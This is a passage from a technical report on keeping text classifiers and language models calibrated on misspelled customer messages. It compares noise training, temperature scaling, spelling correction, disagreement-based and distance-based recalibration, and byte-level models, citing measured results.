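Training cannot prevent some errors. In the example above, 1% of the customers who meant "charged" typed "changed". The model sends their messages to technical support with a confidence of 0.99 and is wrong every time, because nothing in the text shows that they mistyped. Even an ideal model is therefore calibrated only on groups of messages that it can identify from the text, and messages with typos form such a group only when the typos can be detected.

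### A calibrated average of two miscalibrated halves

A model can also be calibrated on the training mixture without being calibrated on either clean or noisy text. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of clean and visibly misspelled messages, and a model reports a confidence of 0.85 for every answer. If 85% of its answers are correct overall, it is calibrated on the test set as a whole. But if it is more accurate on the clean messages than on the misspelled ones, it is underconfident on the clean messages and overconfident on the misspelled ones.

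| Messages | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Misspelled | 0.75 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| All | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

All the answers fall into one confidence bin, where accuracy equals confidence, so the pooled ECE is zero. But the model is 10 points underconfident on clean text and 10 points overconfident on misspelled text. With an acceptance threshold of 0.90, the company would send every message to a clerk, including clean ones that the model sorts correctly 95% of the time. With a threshold of 0.80, it would accept everything, and 25% of the misspelled messages would go to the wrong department, compared with the 15% implied by the model's confidence.

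The pooled ECE is zero only because the halves are equal. If a fraction $q$ of all messages is misspelled, accuracy is $0.95 - 0.20q$, and confidence exceeds it by

$$0.85 - (0.95 - 0.20q) = 0.20q - 0.10$$

The model is underconfident by 8 points overall when 10% of messages are misspelled, and overconfident by 6 points when 80% are. A company that trains and tests on data where half the messages have typos could therefore measure a very low ECE, then get a higher one on a help form where one message in ten has a typo.

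NLL does penalize this problem. With only two options, this model's NLL is 0.42, while a model with the same answers but a confidence of 0.95 on clean text and 0.75 on misspelled text has an NLL of 0.38. Training on NLL therefore gives the model an incentive to separate its confidence on clean and misspelled text, but a weak one. Keeping confidence at 0.85 and raising accuracy on misspelled text to 0.85 would lower NLL by about twice as much.

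In real data, a low overall ECE can also hide poorly calibrated groups. Before fine-tuning, Brom measured an overall ECE of 0.045 for the multilingual version of Laya on Portuguese requests, but 0.312 on those about dates and times. ECE is biased upward in small groups, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it. These groups differ in subject rather than spelling. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) makes a similar comparison for damaged images, treating each type and severity of damage as a separate group. A single temperature worked better there when it had fewer groups to cover.

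### Raising accuracy or lowering confidence

Even when measured only on noisy text, expected calibration error (ECE) may fall because accuracy rises or because confidence falls. Suppose a model trained without synthetic typos has an accuracy of 0.75 and an average confidence of 0.88 on misspelled messages, and a company tries two ways of training it on noise.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
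|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| First noise recipe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Second noise recipe | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

If all three models are overconfident in every bin, both recipes reduce ECE from 0.13 to 0.05. The first recipe sends 80 more of every 1,000 misspelled messages to the right department. The second corrects none of the 250 mistakes, and its value depends on which answers lose confidence. If every answer loses 0.08, the company could have sorted messages the same way without training, by raising its acceptance threshold by 0.08. If wrong answers lose more confidence than right ones, AUROC rises and the clerk catches more mistakes for the same number of reviews.

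So a study of noise training needs to report accuracy and average confidence as well as ECE, for clean and noisy text separately.

### What studies of typo training have measured

None of the noise-training experiments described so far reports these calibration figures, so the accuracy gains that Brom and Tao and colleagues measured don't show whether noise training restores calibration.

A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, compared BERT with a smaller, older type of network on newsgroup posts. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was more than twice as high (9.5% against 4.0%).

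A technical detail of training can also change a model's confidence with little effect on its accuracy. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained the language model DeBERTa to label film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy was 89.0% and its average confidence was 97.1%. When they rescaled the gradients (the values used to update the model's weights) to a standard length during training, accuracy was 88.6% and average confidence was 99.96%.

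The most frustrating gap is that Brom's study, which comes closest to the company's situation, doesn't report ECE or NLL for the noise-trained models. Laya returns a probability for each option, so both could be calculated from the outputs used to measure accuracy. Brom did test the confidence of the ordinary fine-tuned model. He chose acceptance thresholds on clean requests so that at least 95% of the accepted answers would be right, then applied them to requests with the main mixture of typos and other noise. Accuracy among the accepted answers fell below 95% with almost every threshold, in both Portuguese and English.

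The accuracy figures suggest that noise training would not quite solve this problem in Portuguese. The noise-trained model is right on more than 95% of clean requests, so a threshold chosen on clean text can accept nearly all of them. If nearly all the noisy requests pass too, accuracy among them will be close to the model's 94.6% accuracy on all noisy requests, just under the target. Choosing the threshold on noisy requests could fix this by sending a few more of them to a clerk, but it wouldn't show whether the model's confidence had become more accurate.

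Raina and colleagues also trained a model on typos, but they used typos designed to cause errors. They generated these with DeepWordBug, an attack program that alters characters in the words that most affect the model's prediction, and added its output to the training data. Accuracy under this attack rose from 20.1% to 37.4%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell from 89.0% to 87.1%. They compared average confidence for several other training methods but not for this one.

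Raina and colleagues' main finding is that overconfidence can make a model look more robust to attack than it is. An attack program searches for changes to the text that lower the model's confidence in its answer. If the model reports almost 100% confidence for everything, the program has little difference in confidence to guide its search and often fails. Raina and colleagues used a very low temperature to raise an ordinary model's confidence to 99.98% without changing its answers. Its accuracy under the DeepWordBug attack appeared to rise from 20.1% to 65.6%. Most of such gains disappeared when the researchers corrected the temperature before attacking. Training that only made a model more overconfident could therefore look like a successful defence against typos. Tests with random typos don't have this problem, because the typos are generated without using the model's output.

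Research on spelling correction comes close to a direct test but has no equivalent of the company's control run. A corrector's output is the repaired text, and it can't learn to produce that without seeing errors in training. *Refining Corpora from a Model Calibration Perspective for Chinese Spelling Correction* (2024) compares two ways of generating those errors and reports ECE on three datasets. Its method also uses a model's confidence to filter out training examples with more than one valid answer. This would be useful for a help form, where "chaged" poses the same difficulty, but the paper reports that training the filter well takes about a million examples, far more than the company has.

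### Evidence from other kinds of altered text

Training on altered text can make a model less overconfident on clean text. Kim and colleagues tested two ways of altering whole words or punctuation. Easy Data Augmentation (EDA) replaces some words with synonyms and inserts, deletes or swaps others at random. An Easier Data Augmentation (AEDA) only inserts punctuation marks. The table gives accuracy and ECE in per cent, averaged over five runs.

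| Training examples and task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, EDA | ECE, ordinary | ECE, EDA | ECE, AEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth, questions | 94.04 | 93.40 | 4.08 | 2.83 | 4.68 |
| A tenth, film reviews | 91.23 | 91.56 | 7.42 | 5.01 | 6.69 |
| A tenth, newsgroups | 76.58 | 76.01 | 11.37 | 10.52 | 11.49 |
| All, questions | 97.40 | 97.16 | 2.41 | 1.87 | 2.35 |
| All, film reviews | 94.35 | 94.21 | 4.13 | 2.95 | 3.70 |
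| All, newsgroups | 86.00 | 85.74 | 9.51 | 8.69 | 9.85 |

EDA lowered ECE in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Accuracy fell slightly in five of them, so the improvement must have come almost entirely from lower confidence. If the models were overconfident in every bin, average confidence dropped by 0.8 to 2.1 points. NLL also fell in all six comparisons. The largest drop, from 0.43 to 0.30, was on film reviews with a tenth of the data. Accuracy hardly changed there, so most of that drop came from better probabilities.

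AEDA improved ECE in three comparisons and worsened it in the other three. Kim and colleagues conclude that alterations help calibration more when they expose the model to more varied text. If so, a typo generator that makes many kinds of error might help calibration more than one that makes a single kind, but nobody has tested this.

These results come from clean test examples, and better calibration on clean text may not carry over to typos. *UAT-LITE* (2026) provides a small example. Its method makes BERT take its own uncertainty into account as it processes text, without training on noise. On clean film reviews, ECE was 0.055 with the method and 0.062 without it. After random swaps in 5% of the characters, this advantage almost vanished (0.132 with the method and 0.133 without it), and accuracy fell by more than 10 points in both cases. Kim and colleagues' models might do better because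 they were trained on damaged sentences, but the study didn't test them on damaged text.

Kong and colleagues tried to improve BERT's calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar text by training it on two kinds of artificial example. They made both by altering BERT's internal representations of the training texts, not their spelling. For the first kind, they moved one text's representation slightly towards another's and mixed the labels in a similar way. A billing message moved towards a delivery message might get targets of 0.9 for billing and 0.1 for delivery. For the second, they pushed a representation away from the training data, in the direction that most increased the loss, and penalised the model for being confident there. On six datasets, the method gave a lower ECE on familiar text than the alternatives they tested, including temperature scaling and label smoothing. It was also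 better at flagging texts from unfamiliar sources.

The mixed labels resemble the softer targets the company could give ambiguous messages such as the one with "chaged". But Kong and colleagues choose the amount of mixing in advance, so their labels don't reflect how ambiguous a particular misspelling is.

Penalising confidence on unfamiliar inputs is riskier. In Kong and colleagues' tests, the unfamiliar texts came from other datasets or from categories missing from the training data, so none of the available answers was right and it made sense to spread the probability evenly. For "I was chraged twice this mnoth", an even spread would give each of the four departments a confidence of 0.25, although the message clearly belongs in billing. A method that treated every misspelled message as unfamiliar would remove the overconfidence but leave the model too underconfident to be useful.

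### Evidence from images

Research on images has more directly tested how training on altered inputs affects calibration, by measuring calibration on damaged pictures. Ferianc and colleagues compared the accuracy and calibration produced by many kinds of training noise, both on test data like the training data and on data that differed from it. On images, two kinds worked well across tasks: randomly cropping pictures or flipping them from left to right, and AugMix, which applies a sequence of image-processing operations. But they found that improving both accuracy and calibration was complicated, and that the benefits were hard to transfer between domains.

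*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that adversarial training clearly improved calibration on damaged pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. This method makes small changes to each training picture, chosen to raise the model's loss. ECE on pictures with common kinds of damage was 10.5%, compared with 16.6% after ordinary training. After temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number, the figures were 5.8% and 11.3%. The difference stayed at about 6 points, so adversarial training improved calibration in a way that temperature scaling could not.

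The improvement may depend on how closely the training changes resemble the damage in the test. Adversarial training alters many individual pixels, much as visual noise does. If resemblance also matters for text, training on realistic typos should improve calibration on typos more than training on synonyms or extra punctuation would. But the comparison between images and text is loose, because a small change to a pixel only slightly changes a number in the model's input, while a single wrong letter can replace one token with three unrelated ones. The adversarially trained model's ECE was also still high, at 10.5%, and part of the reduction may come from getting more answers right, since the model was chosen for its accuracy on damaged pictures.

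For text, Ferianc and colleagues tested only general-purpose training noise, because their methods for altering inputs realistically work only on images. They single out dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, as the most effective kind for language tasks. Its success with text is not evidence about typos, because dropout leaves the tokens unchanged and so never exposes the model to misspellings. Karpukhin and colleagues describe their own character noise as similar in spirit to dropout, but character noise does change the input text.

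### Calibration on clean text afterwards

A model that becomes less confident on noisy text may also become less confident on clean text. Losing a few points of confidence on clean text would improve calibration if the model was overconfident before the training, but would worsen it for a model like Qwen3-32B, which was probably already slightly underconfident on the clean French questions.

No study of character-noise training reports whether the trained model is overconfident or underconfident on clean text. EDA made Kim and colleagues' models less overconfident on clean text without obviously making them underconfident. Adversarial training of DeBERTa did not have this benefit. The next table shows Raina and colleagues' results on clean film reviews, in per cent. Overconfidence is the difference between the other two figures.

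| Training method | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 97.08 | 8.1 |
| PGD | 88.24 | 97.56 | 9.3 |
| ASCC | 87.77 | 97.50 | 9.7 |
| DDi-AT | 87.90 | 99.97 | 12.1 |

All three alternatives train on harmful changes to the vectors that represent words. PGD makes small changes in whatever direction does the most damage, and ASCC limits the changes to mixtures of a word's synonyms. Confidence showed no sign of dropping with either method. It rose by one to two points, but this is not much larger than the variation between runs and may be chance. DDi-AT made the model almost certain of every answer, which Raina and colleagues traced to the same gradient rescaling that made their ordinary model overconfident.

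PGD narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy when an attack program replaced words in the reviews with synonyms. Accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.7% and average confidence rose from 86.0% to 87.3%, which reduced overconfidence from about 66 points to 61. The improvement came entirely from higher accuracy, since the rise in confidence alone would have widened the gap. Synonym attacks are much more damaging than ordinary typos, so the size of these figures is a poor guide to results on a help form. The results still show that training on difficult inputs doesn't always make a model more cautious.

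The model is probably most likely to be underconfident on clean text when the generator adds more typos than real customers make. If half of the training messages are noisy and many of those are almost unreadable, a model that can't fully distinguish clean messages from noisy ones will give both a confidence somewhere between the right levels for each, as in the example where every answer got 0.85. Including clean messages in training helps only if the model learns to tell them apart from noisy ones.

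Underconfidence on clean text would give the company's clerk more messages to review. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 messages are clean, and noise training lowers confidence on them by 0.03 without changing any answers. If 5% of the clean messages previously had a confidence between 0.90 and 0.93, those 45 messages now fall below the 0.90 threshold and need review. If the training also stops five wrongly sorted misspelled messages from passing the threshold, and few of the 45 were wrong, the clerk does about nine extra reviews for each mistake caught. That could be worthwhile for disputed payments, but probably not for questions about opening hours.

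## Recalibrating on noisy text and correcting the input

The company can also leave its model unchanged and adjust the confidence after the model answers, or run a spelling corrector on the message before it reaches the model. Both methods are cheaper than noise training and easy to undo, so noise training is worthwhile only if it works better than they do or improves results when combined with them.

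### One temperature fitted on clean text

Fitting a single temperature on clean labelled messages takes the least work of these measures, but the evidence on it looks contradictory. Zhang and colleagues found that it barely helped BERT on misspelled tweets. Yu and colleagues fitted one temperature per model on 840 clean French questions, which cut ECE on the heavily altered test questions by more than half in all six models. The table gives ECE in per cent.

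| Model and text | Clean-fitted temperature | ECE on clean text | ECE on noisy text | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tweets at 20% noise | 1.03 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, French | 1.15 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, French | 1.22 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, French | 0.82 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, French | 2.03 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, French | 1.89 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 6.1 |
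| Gemma-3-27B, French | 2.38 | 16.4 | 16.6 | 3.1 |

The second and third columns explain most of the conflict. BERT was already well calibrated on clean tweets, so the temperature fitted to them was close to 1 and changed almost nothing. Nearly all of its calibration error on noisy tweets came from the noise, and clean tweets contain no information about that noise. Gemma-3-27B was badly overconfident even on clean tweets, and typos made it only slightly worse, so a temperature that corrected its overconfidence on clean tweets also removed most of its calibration error on noisy ones.

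The severity of the noise also matters. BERT lost 25 points of accuracy at the 20% level, while the French models lost less than two. Yu and colleagues also fitted separate temperatures on the heavily altered questions, and these were close to the temperatures for the clean questions. The largest change was from 1.89 to 1.81, for Gemma-3-12B. With noise this light, labelled noisy messages would have added very little.

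Zhang and colleagues' results on other tasks fit this explanation. For BERT, the temperature fitted on clean text was 1.52 for matching questions to answers and 1.71 for sorting news, and it lowered ECE on noisy text by about 40% on both tasks. The company can therefore predict how much a temperature fitted on clean text will help. In the earlier example, its model was overconfident by 2 points on clean messages and 11 on misspelled ones. The temperature would remove roughly 2 points of overconfidence, leaving about 9 on the misspelled messages.

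Anyone deploying a model should fit the temperature on their own messages. Yu and colleagues used one temperature per model across seven tasks. This lowered overall NLL but raised it on some tasks. Fitting a separate temperature for each task reversed most of those increases.

If clean messages provide too little information about the noise, the company can add synthetic typos to its labelled validation messages and fit a temperature on those. But a single temperature is a compromise between clean and misspelled messages. The model that reported 0.85 for everything was right on 95% of clean messages and 75% of misspelled ones. With four departments and the remaining probability spread evenly, the clean messages need a temperature of 0.70 and the misspelled ones 1.29. The company could use a spelling checker to choose which to apply. This would also move misspelled messages down the ranking,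 which a single temperature can't do. The checker would miss any typo that produces a real word, and the studies discussed here don't test this method, but it is easy to try.

### Raising the temperature as noise increases

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to adapt the temperature without labels for the noisy text. Their transferable temperature scaling multiplies the clean temperature by one plus a measured shift $s$:

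$$T_{\text{noisy}} = (1 + s)\,T_{\text{clean}}$$

In the main version, $s$ is the relative rise in the entropy of the model's output, averaged over $N$ messages:

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{H_i^{\text{noisy}} - H_i^{\text{clean}}}{H_i^{\text{clean}}}$$

Entropy rises as the probabilities become more even. Suppose the model gives a clean message 0.97 for billing and 0.01 for each other department, an entropy of 0.168. For the misspelled copy, it gives billing 0.90 and splits the rest evenly, which raises the entropy to 0.435, a relative rise of 1.59. If this rise is typical and the clean temperature is 1.03, the new temperature is (1 + 1.59) × 1.03 = 2.67, close to the method's average of 2.69 for BERT on tweets. The model's confidence in billing for the misspelled message then falls from 0.90 to 0.53.

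The second version replaces the rise in entropy with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the model's outputs on clean and noisy text that is zero when they match. The table shows ECE averaged over five noise levels and four types of noise.

| Task and model | No scaling | Clean temperature | Entropy version | Distance version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, BERT | 0.133 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
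| Question and answer, RoBERTa | 0.135 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| News, BERT | 0.083 | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.039 |
| News, RoBERTa | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Tweets, BERT | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.076 | 0.155 |
| Tweets, RoBERTa | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.068 | 0.163 |
| Average | 0.149 | 0.117 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

These improvements are large, but they occur mostly at high noise levels. On tweets at the lowest noise level, the entropy version did about as well as ensemble temperature scaling, a more flexible method fitted on clean text. That method's overall average was 0.096. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, a temperature fitted on labelled text with synthetic noise.

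The formula doesn't account for accuracy. It raises the temperature when entropy rises, which was not the right correction for the French questions. Average confidence fell in all six models, so their entropy presumably rose, yet the best-fitting temperature fell slightly in four of them. Qwen3-32B was already underconfident, and this method would probably have made it more so. Conversely, if a model's probabilities barely respond to typos, the method would leave its temperature almost unchanged however many mistakes it made.

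Very confident models can also distort the average. If confidence drops from 0.999 to 0.99, entropy rises from 0.009 to 0.067, which alone would multiply the temperature by 7.4. A few such messages could dominate $s$. Comparing the average entropy of the two sets would be safer than averaging the ratios.

The method needs a batch of noisy messages at deployment and, as written, a clean copy of each, which customers don't send. The company could create pairs with its typo generator, but then it would also have labels and could simply fit a temperature. Or it could compare the average entropy of this week's messages with that of its clean validation set. This comparison can react to noise that nobody foresaw, such as errors from a faulty scanner, but it would also react if customers began asking harder questions with perfect spelling.

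A batch with few typos causes another problem. If one message in ten behaves like the example above and the others are clean, $s$ is only 0.16 and the temperature is 1.19. Confidence in the misspelled message falls from 0.90 to 0.84, which is too little if 0.53 was right. Confidence in the clean messages also falls, from 0.97 to 0.94, although they needed no correction.

### Using the distance from the training messages

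Gasparin and Detommaso (2024), in *Distance-aware Calibration for Pre-trained Language Models*, adjust each message separately. They object that transferable temperature scaling needs samples of the same noise on which it will later be used. Their method measures the distance $d$ between the model's internal vector for a new message and the nearest vectors from the training set. With $K$ options, it then mixes the model's probabilities with an even spread:

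$$p'_j = e^{-\phi d}\,p_j + \frac{1 - e^{-\phi d}}{K}$$

The number $\phi$ controls how quickly confidence falls with distance. With four departments, a confidence of 0.97 becomes 0.90 if $e^{-\phi d}$ is 0.9 for a slightly unusual message, and 0.61 if $e^{-\phi d}$ is 0.5. In one example, typos damage four words of a positive film review, turning "rich" into "r8ch" and "human" into "h7man". The uncalibrated model switches to the wrong label with a confidence of 1.00, and the method lowers this to 0.58. Confidence in the clean review stays at 0.99.

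Gasparin and Detommaso tested the method on film reviews and newsgroup posts with keyboard typos and random edits. It gave a lower ECE on noisy text than a temperature fitted on clean text, especially above the lightest noise level. To choose $\phi$, they used up to 1,000 ordinary validation examples and 1,000 texts from another dataset, which need no labels for the company's task. The company would also have to store a vector for every training message.

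The method treats messages far from the training set alike, whether they have typos or concern a new product. It can only lower confidence, so it can't help an underconfident model. It may also work less well after noise training. If the stored vectors include misspelled training messages, new misspelled messages will have closer neighbours and lose less confidence, whether or not the model now gets them right.

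### Asking a reasoning model five times

*DisCal* uses disagreement between runs to correct a reasoning model's final-token probability, which hardly reacts to typos:

1. The model answers the misspelled problem five times.
2. The first answer becomes the official one, and its per-token average probability is $C$.
3. The method computes the entropy $H$ of the five answers and the share $S$ of the most common one.
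4. It multiplies $C$ by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{C} = C \cdot \sigma(w_H H + w_S S + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The researchers fitted the three parameters on GSM8K training problems with errors in 30% of the words, using answers from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The training objective favors confidence that is close to correctness, both for each answer and in each confidence bin, and that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Fitting takes seconds and leaves the model unchanged. The average values were $w_H = -3.11$, $w_S = 1.21$ and $b = 0.90$. Five answers can agree or differ in only seven patterns, so these values give seven possible gates.

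| How the five answers split | $H$ | $S$ | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 4 + 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 3 + 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 3 + 1 + 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 2 + 2 + 1 | 1.05 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.33 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.61 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The answers to the dice problem described earlier split 3 to 2, so confidence fell from 0.9995 to 0.385. The house problem received four different answers, and confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.06.

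The same three parameters worked on other datasets and models. The next table gives the range of ECE across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters at 30% noise.

| Dataset | Final-token probability | Share of five answers that agree | DisCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (easy) | 0.163–0.267 | 0.088–0.108 | 0.052–0.074 |
| GSM8K (medium) | 0.230–0.358 | 0.133–0.154 | 0.049–0.108 |
| AIME (hard) | 0.439–0.472 | 0.237–0.342 | 0.061–0.080 |

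On SVAMP, DisCal reduced the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's ECE from 0.267 to 0.052 and raised its AUROC from 0.644 to 0.825. DisCal had the lowest ECE in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

Simple agreement was the strongest existing method in 7 of the 12. It uses the same five answers as DisCal, so both take five times as much computation as a single answer. But the comparison favours DisCal, because the researchers fitted its parameters on labelled noisy problems and did no fitting for agreement. For the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, agreement had an ECE of 0.141, DisCal with unfitted parameters of −1, 1 and 0 had 0.125, and fitted DisCal had 0.049, so most of the advantage came from the fitting. A company could probably get much of that advantage by recording how often the answer is right for each pattern in the table of gates. Fitting barely improved the ranking, raising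 AUROC from 0.843 to 0.849.

The gates also limit confidence to 0.89, even if all five answers match and $C$ is 1, so a company with an acceptance threshold of 0.90 would send every message to a clerk. On AIME, answers in the top confidence bin were right 91% to 94% of the time, already above that limit. The underconfidence is likely to be worse on clean text, where unanimous answers are probably right more often, but the paper gives no results for DisCal there. The company would have to lower the threshold or refit the parameters on its own mixture of clean and misspelled messages.

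Another weakness is that the gate doesn't depend on whether the first answer belongs to the majority. If the first run outputs "delivery" and four others output "billing", "delivery" gets the same gate of 0.58 as "billing" would. Using the most common answer would avoid this and would probably be more accurate too.

On swapped letters, the most realistic typos in the study, DisCal improved calibration only slightly. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.126 on GSM8K and from 0.116 to 0.114 on SVAMP. Confidence became much better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with AUROC on GSM8K rising from 0.594 to 0.873. On GSM8K, ECE after DisCal ranged from 0.096 to 0.134 for the four typo types tested separately, well above the 0.049 for the mixture. If these figures come from the same model, overconfidence on some types must have cancelled underconfidence on others in the mixture.

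Asking five times is useless for a decision model such as Laya, which computes the same probabilities on every run, but it suits a product that writes out its reasoning. If the provider hides token probabilities, the company can leave out $C$. For one model, Skywork-7B, leaving it out raised ECE on GSM8K from 0.059 to 0.117, still below the 0.149 for agreement.

### Correcting the spelling first

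A spelling corrector tries to fix errors before the model reads the text. Yu and colleagues ran LanguageTool, a grammar and spelling checker, on their French questions. They accepted its first suggestion only if it restored an apostrophe or accents, or replaced one letter, other than the first, with one from a neighbouring key. The table shows the results on the heavily altered questions, with the accuracy columns in percentage points.

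| Model | Accuracy lost to errors | Recovered by correction | NLL, no measure | NLL, temperature | NLL, correction | NLL, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.79 | 0.92 | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.31 | 0.77 | 0.589 | 0.576 | 0.581 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.34 | 0.63 | 1.130 | 0.927 | 1.132 | 0.920 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.16 | 0.21 | 0.806 | 0.645 | 0.801 | 0.634 |
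| Gemma-3-27B | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.897 | 0.605 | 0.879 | 0.592 |

Correcting the input recovered about half of the accuracy that the Qwen3 models had lost, which is similar to what noise training did for Laya in Portuguese. The gains are small, though, and the 95% intervals for Qwen3-32B and the two smaller Gemma models include zero.

Combining input correction with a temperature fitted on clean text gave the best Brier score and NLL for every model, at both levels of noise. Correction alone barely changed ECE (16.6% to 16.4% for Gemma-3-27B), because it doesn't reduce the overconfidence that these models have on clean text. The temperature removed most of that overconfidence but couldn't change any answers. Adding correction to the temperature made little difference to ECE, and in four of the six models it slightly raised ECE on the heavily altered questions.

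The test favored the corrector because its rules for accepting a suggestion match the rules that created the errors. The acceptance rules would reject the right corrections for "chraged" and "mnoth", since a swap changes two letters. A company would need looser rules, which would also accept more wrong corrections.

For Qwen3-8B, correction turned 83 wrong answers into right ones and 52 right answers into wrong ones. Most of those 52 had probably been right only by luck, rather than being spoiled by bad corrections. The errors in the text had turned 115 right answers wrong and 55 wrong answers right, and a perfect corrector would reverse both changes by restoring the original questions. The corrector's effect on clean text is a better test of its mistakes. There it broke only 3 to 10 of 3,360 answers per model and repaired 2 to 9.

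### Names, codes and lost doubt

Messages sent through a help form contain words that a general corrector doesn't know. Suppose the company's app is called Delivr and a customer writes "I can't log in to Delivr". If the corrector changes the name to "Deliver", the model could choose delivery instead of technical support. The corrector may also change surnames and order codes. A changed surname rarely affects which department should get a message, but a changed product code may. Yu and colleagues' check on clean questions covers all words together, so it doesn't show how often names are wrongly changed.

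The company can reduce the risk by giving the corrector a list of its products and setting it to skip anything that contains a digit. It should also keep the original message for the clerk. Before using the corrector, the company can test it on a few hundred clean messages and read every change.

Ambiguous typos are harder to deal with. In the earlier example, 80% of the customers who wrote "chaged" meant "charged", so a corrector will choose that word. The model then receives an ordinary question about a charge and may answer "billing" with 0.99 confidence, though it will be right only 80% of the time. Correction can worsen calibration even when the corrector picks the most likely word, because it removes the only sign that the message was ambiguous.

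A corrector that returns several candidates with probabilities can keep the doubt. The model reads each candidate $c$, and the company averages the results:

$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \tilde{x})\, p(y \mid c)$$

If the model gives "billing" a probability of 0.99 for "charged" and 0.01 for "changed", the average weighted by the candidates' probabilities is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.79. This method requires good candidate probabilities and one run of the model per candidate, so it makes sense only for words whose leading candidates have similar probabilities.

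### Choosing a measure

The choice depends mainly on whether the typos have cost the company accuracy, since no temperature can win that back. A reasonable order of work is:

1. Measure accuracy and average confidence on labelled clean messages and on real misspelled ones. If typos hardly change either, noise training has nothing to repair.
2. Fit a temperature on clean messages if the model is miscalibrated there, then measure the misspelled messages again. For errors as light as those in the French study, this may be enough.
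3. If accuracy on misspelled messages is still too low, test a corrector with a list of protected names. It needs no training and leaves most clean messages untouched.
4. Train on noise and compare the result with the corrected version of the original model, on the same messages. Noise training has the better chance with scanning errors, ambiguous typos and languages without a good corrector. To use both, run the corrector on the noisy training messages too, so that the model learns from the mistakes the corrector leaves behind.
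5. Fit the temperature again on the finished system, because training and correction both change its confidence. Use labelled messages with a realistic share of typos. If confidence is still too high on misspelled messages and too low on clean ones, try a separate temperature for each.
6. Use an unlabelled method, such as the entropy or distance adjustment, when the noise is likely to change faster than anyone can label new messages.

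If the company uses a generative model that reasons before answering, it should check whether several answers to the same message agree before it relies on any temperature. If five answers per message cost too much, it can ask for one and request the other four only when a mistake would be expensive, as with a disputed payment.

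## Using a byte-level or character-level model instead

Noise training, recalibration and spelling correction all keep the subword tokenizer, which splits a typo like "doctro" into two or three unfamiliar pieces. A company that expects many typos could instead choose a model that reads characters or bytes. In most comparisons, such models lose less accuracy on misspelled text than subword models, but the advantage ranges from large to almost nothing. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well calibrated these models are on noisy text.

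### What a typo changes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, "é" takes two, and a Korean syllable takes three. A byte-level model has one learned vector for each of the 256 values and a few more for special symbols, so it receives "month" as five vectors. The typo "monrh" leaves four of the five unchanged. A swap such as "mnoth" changes two positions, and a missing letter shifts the later bytes one place left but doesn't alter them.

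A typo changes less of the input to a byte-level or character-level model, but the model may still not recognize the word. The vector for a single letter carries hardly any meaning, so the network has to build each word from its letters. A model trained mostly on clean text may still fail to connect "monrh" with "month".

In some scripts, a single typing error can also change several bytes. In Korean, one wrong key can turn 한 into 헌, which changes two of the syllable's three bytes. For a model that reads the letters inside each syllable, only one input would change. *KOMBO* (2026) compared Korean models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, at typo rates from 0% to 40%. Models with subword vocabularies were highly vulnerable, while the performance of those that read single characters or letters declined gradually.

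### The main designs

The simplest design runs the whole network on every byte. *ByT5* (2021) introduced such a model, a byte-level variant of the T5 language model. CANINE, another early model, reads characters and shortens the sequence before passing it through a deep stack of layers. *Token-free Models for Sarcasm Detection* (2025) describes both, along with Charformer, which learns its own units from short runs of characters.

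Running a large network on every byte is slow, so many newer models group bytes into chunks and run their largest network once per chunk. The Byte Latent Transformer starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard to predict. After "technica" the next letter is almost certain, so it can stay in the same chunk, while the first letter of the next word is much harder to guess.

H-Net learns the boundaries as part of its training. As Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, explain, it compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes and computes the probability of a boundary between them:

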